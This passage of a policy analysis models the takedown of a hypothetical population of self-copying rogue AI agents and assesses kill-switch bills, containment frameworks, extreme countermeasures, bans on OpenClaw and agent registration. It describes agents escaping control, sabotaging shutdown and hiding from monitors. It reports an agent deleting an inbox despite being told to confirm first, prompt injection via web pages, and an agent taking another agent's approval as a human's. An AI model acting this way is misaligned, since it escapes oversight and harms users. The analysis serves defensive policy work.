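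This is about as well as a takedown can go, yet Emotet was spreading again within a year. Money may be part of the reason. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) cites figures from Britain's National Crime Agency showing that the group moved $10.5 million through a single virtual currency platform over two years and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure in the same period. The infrastructure spending comes to less than $700 a day, so the group could probably afford to replace every server. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021), a report by a network of investigative journalists, mentions that Ukrainian police identified two participants. But Emotet's customers still wanted infected machines, so anyone who knew how to run the business and remained free had a reason to restart it.

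A rogue population would be easier to disrupt than Emotet in one respect, because the 8,000 copies that call commercial models might depend on only a handful of providers, while Emotet ran on several hundred servers around the world. The open-weight copies would be harder to disrupt. Each can decide what to do next without a central server, so police who seized one server might gain control of only one copy. Emotet also needed people to bring it back, presumably over some months, whereas agents that survive a takedown could start copying themselves again within the hour.

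### How much time a takedown buys

By the recovery formula given earlier, if a one-day campaign removes 99% of the 10,000 copies, the remaining 100 grow back to 10,000 in about 46 days. If the commercial providers instead close every rogue account but nobody removes the 2,000 open-weight copies, the population needs about 2.3 doublings to recover, which takes about 16 days. All 10,000 copies would then run open weights, so closing accounts a second time would remove none of them.

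Both figures assume constant growth. Agents that survived a real takedown might grow more slowly because they had lost their income, or faster because the takedown had left them more unguarded machines and easy victims. The figures are therefore rough, but they suggest that even a very good sweep would set an outbreak back by only weeks.

Repeated sweeps work far better than a single one. If the copies double every week, a campaign has to remove half of them every week just to hold the population steady. If it removed 90% every week, 10,000 copies would fall to fewer than one after six weeks (10,000 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.6). Unlike a single coordinated day of action, a sustained campaign requires permanent staff, a shared and constantly updated list of signs for recognising copies, and hosting companies that respond to requests at weekends.

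### Whether partial removal makes things worse

The six-week result also depends on every copy being equally easy to remove. It would change if each weekly sweep caught 90% of the copies that call commercial models but only 40% of those that run open weights.

| Week | Calling commercial models | Running open weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
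| 2 | 320 | 2,880 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 13 | 4,147 | 4,160 |
| 6 | fewer than 1 | 5,972 | 5,972 |
| 9 | 0 | 10,320 | 10,320 |

By week 2, the total number of copies has fallen by two-thirds, but nine in ten of those left run open weights, and the number of open-weight copies is growing by 20% a week. An official who tracked only the total would miss this growth.

A takedown can remove the agents that are easiest to shut down and leave the others to multiply, much as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones. Some people conclude that nobody should attempt a takedown unless it is likely to remove every copy. A related argument is that clumsy early agents use up the easiest money and the most gullible victims, so removing them leaves more for a more capable successor.

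In the same example, however, doing nothing is worse. Without takedowns, the open-weight copies alone would number over a million by week 9, compared with 10,320 with them. The sweeps raised the hard-to-remove agents' share of the population but greatly reduced their number. Partial removal would backfire only if it made the survivors multiply faster, either by freeing resources they were competing for or by producing new kinds of agent that are harder to catch. Both could happen, but competition is probably weak while a population is small. Selection also requires inherited differences, and copies that are still nearly identical have few. A takedown that closes one data centre more or less at random does not favour the agents that are harder to remove.

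The usual case for acting early also needs some care. With constant growth, removing 99% of the copies today or four weeks from now leaves exactly the same number at week 10 (102,400). Delay allows more damage in the meantime, of course, and it makes the job bigger. Most importantly, it reduces the chance of getting every copy. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of escaping a sweep, the chance that none escapes is 0.99ⁿ for *n* copies. That is about 90% for 10 copies, 37% for 100, and practically zero for 10,000. (In reality, copies that share a trait would tend to escape together, so the odds would be less tidy.)

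If it doubled every week, the hypothetical outbreak reached 100 copies about 46 days before governments first met about it. A delay of nearly eight weeks, like OpenAI's in the Hugging Face case, would use up the whole period in which a takedown sweep had a decent chance of removing every copy.

The antibiotic comparison is therefore a reason to improve takedowns rather than abandon them. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one will probably be killed by another. For the same reason, hosts, model providers, payment companies and network operators should act together, and investigators should put most of their effort into the copies that are hardest to remove.

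### The AI Kill Switch Act

A government can already shut down a commercial model if it finds a suitable law, though the order can also cut off many users it doesn't target. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the controls followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

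Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to give the government a dedicated shutdown power. They introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would leave out a model in the year of its release, when it is untried and might be most likely to surprise people. The Department of Homeland Security could perhaps fix this, since it would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

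Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, and suspend a particular account or pattern of use. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days, such as a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct.

A loss of control also counts as a covered incident. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarised the definition as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill more broadly covers any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of risk. Its examples include a system changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. A coding assistant that strayed from its task might technically qualify.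 The main protection against overreaction is that the government's order must be proportionate to the incident.

The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

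Emergency shutdown orders could be very effective against the 8,000 copies that call commercial models. The most useful part is probably the power to suspend a pattern of use, because it could remove the agents without repeating what happened to Anthropic's customers in June. Somebody would still have to be able to describe the pattern.

The order would not stop the other 2,000 copies, because it binds a company, and a model's publisher cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. Many publishers of open models would probably fall outside the bill anyway. A model as small as Qwen3.6-27B, one of those that copied themselves in the laboratory, almost certainly cost far less than $100 million to train. Homeland Security has to consider how companies release their weights when it revises the definitions, so it might bring more publishers under the law. It could then fine them, but the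 fines would not stop the downloaded copies from running.

The sponsors of the AI kill switch bill somewhat overstate what it would do. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a response to the problems that the Hugging Face break-in caused. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to third parties. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. In late November, the bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ended.

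Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the whole debate is misguided. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems are not yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and reports that he would rather have mandatory monitoring. He is right that no self-sustaining population of rogue agents exists, although agents have taken over computers in the laboratory when told to. He is also right that monitoring is valuable, since a provider has to find rogue accounts before it can suspend them. But as OpenAI's response to its June alert showed, somebody also needs the authority and the willingness to stop any rogue agents that are found. The Senate has not been persuaded so far. In September, it blocked a similar bill from the Republican John Kennedy, which would have required developers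 to install a shutdown capability.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which deals with finding agents. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards for organisations that have agents on their networks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) connects the bill to the growing number of incidents and to Washington's slow response.

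*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, describes standards under which an organisation should keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time, and be able to revoke their access at any moment. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, while for everyone else the standards would be guidance. Supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, whose network security and internet infrastructure businesses might benefit.

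In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer compares verifiable identities for AI agents to licence plates, which tell a police officer who is responsible for a car. Rogue agents would not apply for an identity, but if legitimate agents had one, a hospital could refuse entry to any agent without it and more easily spot an unauthorised agent already inside. This would help on managed networks. But nobody keeps track of what runs on a server that an agent has rented for itself, or on household TV boxes, and agents shut out of hospitals could move to such devices.

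Lawler uses the bill to argue against slowing AI development. "A pause is not a safeguard," he said, because it would not list the agents already on a hospital's network. He is right that a pause doesn't protect against agents already at large, but the case for limiting training concerns agents built on later models. A government could pass the bill and also limit training.

### Containing agents and eliminating them

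Suspending an account or blocking a connection may stop an agent without destroying it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore proposes a two-stage response. Containment cuts a rogue system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or power. "Threat neutralization" then eliminates the system while the restrictions are in place. If officials lift the restrictions before elimination is complete, the danger returns to roughly its level before containment. In the Emotet operation, redirecting the infected computers was containment, and cleaning them was elimination.

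The AI Kill Switch Act is mostly about containment. It sets out in detail how an order begins and how a company can appeal, but it has no test for when an order should end. After a full shutdown, officials would face intense pressure to restore service, not only from the developer but also from hospitals and power companies. Without a standard to apply, an official would find it hard to keep the order in place until someone had checked whether any rogue agents had survived.

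Gruetzemacher also distinguishes two approaches to containment. Circuit breakers are automatic and quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash, and they suit accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. Against a system that resists, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps and keeping each step in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone. Self-copying agents that adapt to countermeasures call for escalation, because a brief shutdown would only interrupt them.

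The steps fall into three severity classes. Class 0 measures affect a single facility at most. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters, whole cloud regions or parts of a network, and Class 2 extends to electricity and industrial production. As a rough rule, a government should use a class of measures only when the incident does about as much damage as the measures would. The invented outbreak fits the framework's description of a swarm, in which each agent is fairly unsophisticated but the population is hard to eradicate because it is spread over cloud servers and household devices. Account closures would come first, and Class 1 measures would be hard to justify unless the agents were doing very serious harm.

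Gruetzemacher describes a short window just after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on a few identifiable machines and has not yet built up reserves. This is probably the best argument for drastic action at the start, since closing one data centre for a day is a small disruption if it prevents a spread that would later require closing a region.

The framework leaves out how to detect an incident and how to verify that it is over. These are arguably the hardest parts, and in 2026 detection often failed. A contained agent may leave dormant copies, and a network with dormant copies looks much like one without them. Gruetzemacher mentions one nearly certain remedy, replacing the affected infrastructure entirely, but doubts that anyone would do it short of an almost existential disaster.

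### Shutting down the internet, and worse

If ordinary takedowns failed, a government might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three. It covers only options that the United States could conceivably use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatened the survival of the government or human wellbeing on a huge scale. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

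One option is to shut down the internet by manipulating the protocols that route traffic, disrupting the domain name system, or physically disconnecting key equipment. This could slow a rogue AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to work, and even a partial one would badly disrupt essential services. A shutdown would also hinder the people trying to find the copies, who need the internet for much the same reasons as the agents.

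Another option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts it to a tenth, so data centres might survive a pulse that disabled the power grid. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for a first strike.

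The least destructive option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", programs that would multiply quickly and compete with the rogue system for computing power, and hunter/killer systems that would seek it out. Nobody knows whether either would work against a sophisticated opponent, and either could itself escape control. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, which makes releasing one during an outbreak unappealing.

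Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so preventing such a scenario is the top priority. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as segmenting a network or cutting the power to a data centre, so the conclusion doesn't apply to them. It does mean there is no dependable last resort if an ordinary takedown fails. The extreme options would do far more harm than a swarm of scamming agents, and they might not stop something much more dangerous.

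### Why treat the symptom at all

A takedown treats the symptoms even when it removes every copy. The duty to keep a working off switch is a partial exception, because it would apply to each new model that meets the tests and could make later outbreaks of hosted agents less severe. But it will probably affect a smaller share of rogue agents as open models catch up with hosted ones and more agents can run without a provider.

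Takedowns are still indispensable, partly because of the damage they prevent. If each copy in the hypothetical outbreak does $100 of damage a week through scams and stolen computing time, 46 days of unchecked doubling would cause about $143 million in damage. A sweep that removed 99% of the copies on the first day would reduce that to about $1.4 million. Growth would probably slow before the unchecked population reached a million, so the real difference would be smaller, but the sweep would still protect people's savings even though it treats only a symptom.

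The other reason is speed. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would then have 90 days to write the rules, and changes to how companies train their models would surely take longer. In 90 days, a population of agents that doubled every week would grow more than 7,000-fold if nothing slowed it. Only measures aimed at the agents already at large can take effect in that time.

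How a government carries out a takedown also affects what it can do about the cause afterwards. The requirement to preserve weights and activity records matters because investigators would need those records to work out why the agents began copying themselves. OpenAI could trace the July break-in to a file left on 8 May because it still had the logs. If hosting companies wiped thousands of rented servers in a hurry, the outbreak might end without anyone knowing what to change in the next model.

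## Bans on autonomous agents

Takedowns and shutdown orders leave it legal to run an agent. During an outbreak, some politicians would probably want to go further and ban agents. A government could, for example, ban a named product, keep agents out of certain places such as government offices, or ban any agent that acts without a person approving each step.

Governments have already banned AI products from particular companies and in particular settings, sometimes both at once. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security barred civilian agencies from buying or using products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, because sensitive data could reach Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*). That order covers one company and applies only inside government. A ban on all unapproved action by AI agents would cover far more people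 and be much harder to draft.

### How OpenClaw spread

The best evidence on bans comes from OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework described earlier. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, described it as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life.

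That access also worried people. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting Yue's inbox anyway. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. Strangers can also misuse the access by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Fortune (2026) reported that people had tricked OpenClaw agents in this way into uploading financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Krebs on Security reports that an attacker also installed OpenClaw on thousands of systems without their owners' consent, by slipping a malicious package into an official update of Cline, a coding assistant.

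### Who restricted it

Companies were the first to impose bans. In early February, Seo (2026) reported in *AI Freely Controls Computers* that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun (also known as Karrot) had told their employees not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao said it wanted to protect its information assets, and its notice covered the internal network and work devices. These were company rules, and employees could still run the software at home, although the headline of Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks* attributes the restrictions to the country. In the United States, Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report that a Meta executive had told a team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

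China's industry ministry at first only warned about insecure installations, but in March the authorities went further. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some notices banned it outright, including on personal phones connected to the office network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Others only required prior approval. Several organisations had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal.

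The grounds for these bans were data leaks and outside attacks, much as in South Korea. The bans were not meant to prevent self-copying agents, so it would be unfair to call them failures for not addressing the problem, but they do show how such rules work in practice.

The reports give no end date for either the Chinese or the Korean restrictions, which may still be in force. But Chinese officials soon turned to promoting agents. While the notices were going out, cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies building on OpenClaw. On 17 April, China's computer emergency team published advice on using it safely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment*. Three weeks later, the government issued national guidelines that encouraged the use of agents in 19 areas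 of work. About twelve weeks after Kakao restricted OpenClaw at work, DigitalToday reported that the company had connected its platform of AI tools to OpenClaw so that customers' agents could use services such as its maps and calendar, though Kakao may still have kept OpenClaw away from its own files.

A US order to block foreign access to two Anthropic models was in force by 15 June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*) and had been lifted by 1 July (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate but could comply at once because it hosted the models. No company could do the same for OpenClaw, because anyone can keep a copy of the code.

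Banning an agent by name is also a problem. A law against "Clawdbot" passed in mid-January would have named a product that no longer had that name by February. The Chinese developer MiniMax sells a version called MaxClaw, and Tencent has one called QClaw. A law could cover anything derived from OpenClaw's code, but then somebody would write a similar program from scratch.

### What happened to use

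OpenClaw kept spreading. In mid-March, days after the notices, the security firm SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. Hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters to have engineers install it. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* also described use as growing despite the warnings.

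A national total can rise even if every bank complies, so these figures cannot show whether the bans worked where they applied. Use inside Chinese banks may well have fallen to almost nothing, but no published count compares it before and after March. The figures do suggest that office bans had little effect on people outside the offices. The online marketplace Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales in March as people bought separate machines to run agents on. This is arguably good for the banks, because their data is not on those machines. But it would do nothing to prevent an outbreak, because an agent can copy itself from a home computer as easily as from an office one.

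A price rise may have mattered more than any of the bans. On 4 April, according to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat monthly fee to run Claude through OpenClaw, and some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. Users could switch to Chinese models, some of which cost a twentieth as much as American ones. Still, a rogue agent using somebody's flat-rate subscription adds nothing to the bill, so metered billing incidentally helps because the owner would probably notice the extra charges.

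### Trying to write the definition

A ban on every agent that acts without approval would not have to name products, but it would have to define "agent". China's guidelines define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). That definition is adequate for a policy meant to encourage agents, where borderline cases matter little, but a criminal court would struggle to apply it. For example, a customer-service agent that forgets each conversation when it ends might not have "memory", and its operator would certainly argue that it falls outside the ban.

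A tighter version, drafted here for illustration, might read:

> No person may operate an autonomous agent. An autonomous agent is software that uses a machine-learning model to choose its next action, can carry out that action on a computer, account or device, and can carry out more than one such action without a natural person approving each.

The words "natural person" are meant to exclude permission given by another agent. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, one OpenAI agent took another agent's "GO" as permission.

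The draft does not cover a script that backs up files every night, because no model determines what the script does. This is the right result, but it depends entirely on the phrase about machine learning, without which the law would ban most of the automation on the internet. If the script also used a language model to sort 200 new emails into folders, the model would determine 200 actions that nobody had approved. The draft would probably cover this second script, though it is about as dangerous as the first.

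Under the draft, a coding assistant is legal if the programmer approves every command but illegal if the programmer lets it run tests and fix errors alone. An inspector would have to watch it in use to tell the difference. If an assistant takes 600 actions in an afternoon and each needs ten seconds of thought, the programmer spends 100 minutes approving them. Most people would soon approve commands without reading them, which would comply with the draft without making anyone safer.

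A shop's customer-service agent might look up an order, check the delivery and refund $20. The draft would ban it after the second step, even though it can do very little damage. To fix this, the draft could exempt software that can take only actions from a short list fixed in advance. The list would have to exclude "run any command", or every coding assistant would qualify for the exemption.

The draft plainly covers a research agent inside an AI laboratory that writes code, runs experiments and reads the results for hours without anyone approving each step. For the same reason, it also covers most tests of what agents can do, and the training in which a model practises tasks with many steps. Developers would object that they could no longer find out whether a model is dangerous, and legislators would very likely add an exemption for research and testing, similar to those in California's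 reporting law and the AI Kill Switch Act.

| System | First draft | With exemptions for fixed lists and for research |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup script | legal | legal |
| Script that files email with a model's help | probably banned | legal |
| Coding assistant, every command approved | legal | legal |
| Coding assistant running alone | banned | banned |
| Customer-service agent | banned | legal |
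| Laboratory's research agent | banned | legal |

Each exemption is reasonable, but together they leave a ban that applies mostly to programmers and people who use personal assistants like OpenClaw. The ban misses the agents that AI developers run internally, which include the most capable models and were the source of most of the known incidents of 2026. Removing the research exemption would turn the ban into a halt on training agents, a far bigger decision than most supporters of an emergency ban would think they were making. A compromise would exempt research only if the agents cannot reach outside systems, but the protection would then come from the containment standard, which a government could adopt without banning anything.

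Approval would be more useful if the law required it for fewer actions. The Chinese guidelines, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, distinguish decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. They reserve filing requirements, testing and product recalls for sensitive sectors, and leave everyday uses largely to self-assessment and platform rules. A law aimed at outbreaks could require approval for the few actions an agent needs to copy itself, such as renting a server, opening an account or installing another agent. A programmer might then see two requests a week instead of 600 in an afternoon, and might read them. The software around the model would have to enforce the rule, since Yue's agent ignored an instruction to ask first.

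### Limiting deployment while training continues

If a ban passed with the research exemption, developers could keep training more capable agents but could not sell them. People who want AI development to slow down disagree about whether this would help.

Supporters of a ban argue that it would slow training, even without restricting it directly, by reducing revenue from customers and funding from investors. Customers pay for agents, and investors pay for training because they expect more such customers. MiniMax offers some support for this view. It launched its OpenClaw-based agent in late February, and according to The Star, excitement over OpenClaw helped raise its shares by nearly 640% in the two months after its listing, valuing the company at about $49 billion.

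If a ban cut a developer's budget by a share *c*, and the cost of a given training run halved every year, the developer could afford the run log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) years later than planned. A 20% cut would delay it by about four months, and a 50% cut by a year. The halving is an assumption, and the delays would be shorter if costs fell faster. Some agent use might be unprofitable, in which case banning it would leave a developer with more to spend on research. The Next Web, for example, describes the arrangement that Anthropic ended in April as a subsidy.

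A ban would also free computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that an agent uses five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat conversation. AI companies could train models on the chips that had been serving those agents, so a ban might speed up training for a while before the loss of income slowed it down.

Opponents of bans worry that if only developers can use agents, the public will no longer know how capable they are, and society will lose the chance to learn from weak systems before strong ones arrive. OpenClaw allowed this kind of learning in its first few months. Outsiders found hundreds of installations with their control panels open to the internet, users found that agents ignored instructions to ask before acting, and governments wrote safety advice. The harm was mostly deleted email and some stolen data. A much more capable agent could do far more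 harm while people learned the same lessons.

However, agents can be studied without being sold to everyone. The most alarming behaviour of 2026 was found largely through tests, and outsiders know about it because developers and the UK AI Security Institute published their findings. A ban would hide much less if it came with compulsory reporting and access for independent testers. Without those requirements, the objection that a ban would hide problems is strong. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incident, and if fewer people outside the laboratories used agents, fewer would know what to look for.

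Two kinds of evidence could settle most of the questions about the effects of a deployment ban. One is a record of what developers do with their money and chips after a restriction. The June order on Anthropic's models might have provided this, but it covered one company and ended within weeks, too soon to affect a year's training budget. The other is a list of serious failures and where each first appeared. A deployment ban would sacrifice a lot of knowledge if most failures first appeared in public use after developers' own tests had missed them, and less if most appeared in tests.

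The first argument looks weaker for a ban passed in an emergency. Investors care about income over many years, and recent experience would lead them to expect a short ban. They would also expect agents to stay on sale in other countries. In early April the world's six most-used models, measured in tokens, were all Chinese, and PolicyCN, summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, reports an official target of over 70% uptake of agents and smart devices by 2027. A permanent ban in all the main markets could slow training considerably, but governments are unlikely to agree on one within days. A short national ban would probably delay training modestly and leave the public knowing less about what developers are building. That loss of knowledge would outweigh the delay unless the ban came with limits on training or duties to report.

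### Agents that already ignore the law

In the hypothetical outbreak, nobody controls the 10,000 copies, so the ban has no operator to punish. It would directly affect lawful users, who would switch their agents off.

A ban on autonomous agents could help indirectly. If customers stopped running agents, a model provider could refuse every request that looked like an agent's without cutting off lawful users. That might stop most of the 8,000 copies that call commercial models. A provider could voluntarily suspend agent use today, but it would lose customers to any competitor that did not. A ban would remove that worry. The 2,000 copies running open weights would keep multiplying.

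The ban would restrict the people fighting the outbreak. A security team that uses agents to search thousands of servers for copies would have to approve each step by hand, while the copies doubled every week. Any sensible law would exempt such teams, so its drafters would again have to write exemptions.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think scenarios like this assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can impose computing quotas, credit limits and shutdowns. They are right about agents on supervised accounts, so such limits are worth having. But a copy on a hijacked device, or on a server it pays for with stolen money, has escaped most of them.

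The office bans would be useful because any agent found where none are allowed is a warning sign. If a bank has forbidden OpenClaw and its staff find it running, they know that either an employee has broken the rule or something like the Cline attack has happened, and they don't have to work out whose agent it is. The Chinese order to report existing installations would give a bank the list it needs to start from. A ban protects the bank and any login details an agent could steal there, but copies of the agent can keep spreading elsewhere.

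A lasting ban could also make later outbreaks less likely, because fewer agents would be running. The risk would fall by less than the number of agents, since careful people are more likely to obey. Suppose 900 users are careful and 100 are careless, and a careless user is ten times as likely to lose control of an agent. If a ban stops 90% of the careful users but only 30% of the careless ones, the number of users falls by 84%, while the expected number of lost agents falls by only 58%. That would still make an outbreak from today's models meaningfully less likely. But with training exempt, the agents that careless users ran in later years would be more capable, and so would any that escaped from a laboratory.

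## Licences for hobbyists and controls on downloadable models

A ban on autonomous agents would mainly stop careful people. A licence would leave agents legal but make their owners identify themselves and take some responsibility for what the agents do. Governments could instead control which models developers may publish for download. Licensing could burden millions of people who run agents at home, while publication rules would apply only to developers, who are far fewer.

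### What a licence would require

Under a full licensing scheme, someone who wanted to run an OpenClaw assistant on a spare laptop would have to register with a public body, which would issue an identifier that the agent must show to every website it uses. The owner might also have to buy insurance, as drivers do, or pass a short test on how to limit an agent's spending and how to stop it when it ignores instructions.

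The proposals that governments and legislators have made are narrower. Estonia's is probably the most advanced. According to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), its cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register an "agent code". *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) describes the aim as showing whether a person or that person's agent is acting, and tying the agent's actions to somebody. The reason for the plan, according to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026), is that people who want an agent to act for them may currently have to hand over their entire digital identity. Registration doesn't appear to be required to run an agent, so the code isn't yet a licence.

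In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a draft AI AGENT Act, which CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes as creating a federal registry of trusted agents. According to a Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission would set security and identity standards and certify independent bodies to vet companies that supply agents. Every agent would also have to be linked to its human operator's identity, and online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let users choose at least one approved supplier.

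Warner's draft therefore places most of the duties on suppliers. Hobbyists who assemble an agent from open-source code have no supplier to apply for approval, so the draft might not cover them. If platforms admitted only approved agents, the draft might instead keep hobbyists' agents off those platforms. The Stop Rogue AI Act doesn't solve this problem, since its standards, according to IANS, cover government and corporate networks.

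Delaware is considering a quite different proposal, a supervised trial scheme that would give an agent its own legal entity, able to sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). This would give an injured person a defendant. But an agent that can hold money in its own name depends less on a human owner, which is the wrong direction if the worry is an outbreak.

### How an identifier works

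In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) gives a personal account of the Estonian design. Every resident already has an eleven-digit personal code, which banks, pharmacies and government registers all use to identify them. The code is not secret, and knowing someone else's is useless without that person's ID card or phone and PIN. An agent's code would have the same format but probably begin with a 9. It would be listed in a separate register and identify the agent's owner.

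The owner would then attach mandates to the code. A mandate records who grants authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. Estonians already use mandates to let an accountant file a company's taxes without borrowing the owner's login. A mandate could let an agent prepare a payment but not approve one.

A website must also check that whoever presents a code is entitled to use it. ai-monitor's *Gesetzliche Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Agenten* (2026), a German blog post, outlines several methods. In the simplest, each web request includes a line naming the agent and its operator, much as browsers already identify themselves, but anyone can forge or omit this line. A digital signature is harder to fake. The agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key certified by a trusted body.

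Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent the government 11 pages of objections to the draft plan for registering AI agents, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). It called the draft incomplete and contradictory. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that agents would need authentication and signatures about as strong as those of a person's ID card. Otherwise, a user who gave broad authority to a weakly protected agent could make the whole system less secure. No ministry had approved the draft by its October deadline, but the cabinet approved a bill in November.

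The government has also narrowed the plan so that, at first, only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each. Ilves argues that a code should belong to the owner rather than a particular program, because a person might run dozens of agents and replace them often. Investigators could use such a code to identify whose agent caused the damage, but perhaps not which agent. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, would therefore also record what each agent had permission to do and how authority passed between agents. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, wants AI safety institutes to lead the development of technical standards for this.

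The owner can revoke an identifier by ending the mandate, or the register can do so by marking the code as invalid. Tang and Saadé would also let an agent's authorisation change with its observed behaviour, so that it could lose authorisation for suspicious activity. Revocation keeps the agent out of services that check the code, but it does not stop the software from running or using services that don't check.

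If an agent can copy itself, it matters where its secret key is stored. If the key is in an ordinary file, an agent that copies its own files also copies the key, and every copy presents the same code. This could help, because a website might notice one person's agent logging in from 40 servers, and a single revocation would lock out all 40. If the key is in a chip that nobody can copy, as on an ID card, the new copies have no valid code.

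### What a register can and cannot trace

A register would be most useful in the first few days. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of an agent that copies itself overnight. A hosting company that asked for a code could have contacted the agent's user while there were only two copies. Even if the copies had ignored her, she could have revoked the code and given investigators the original files.

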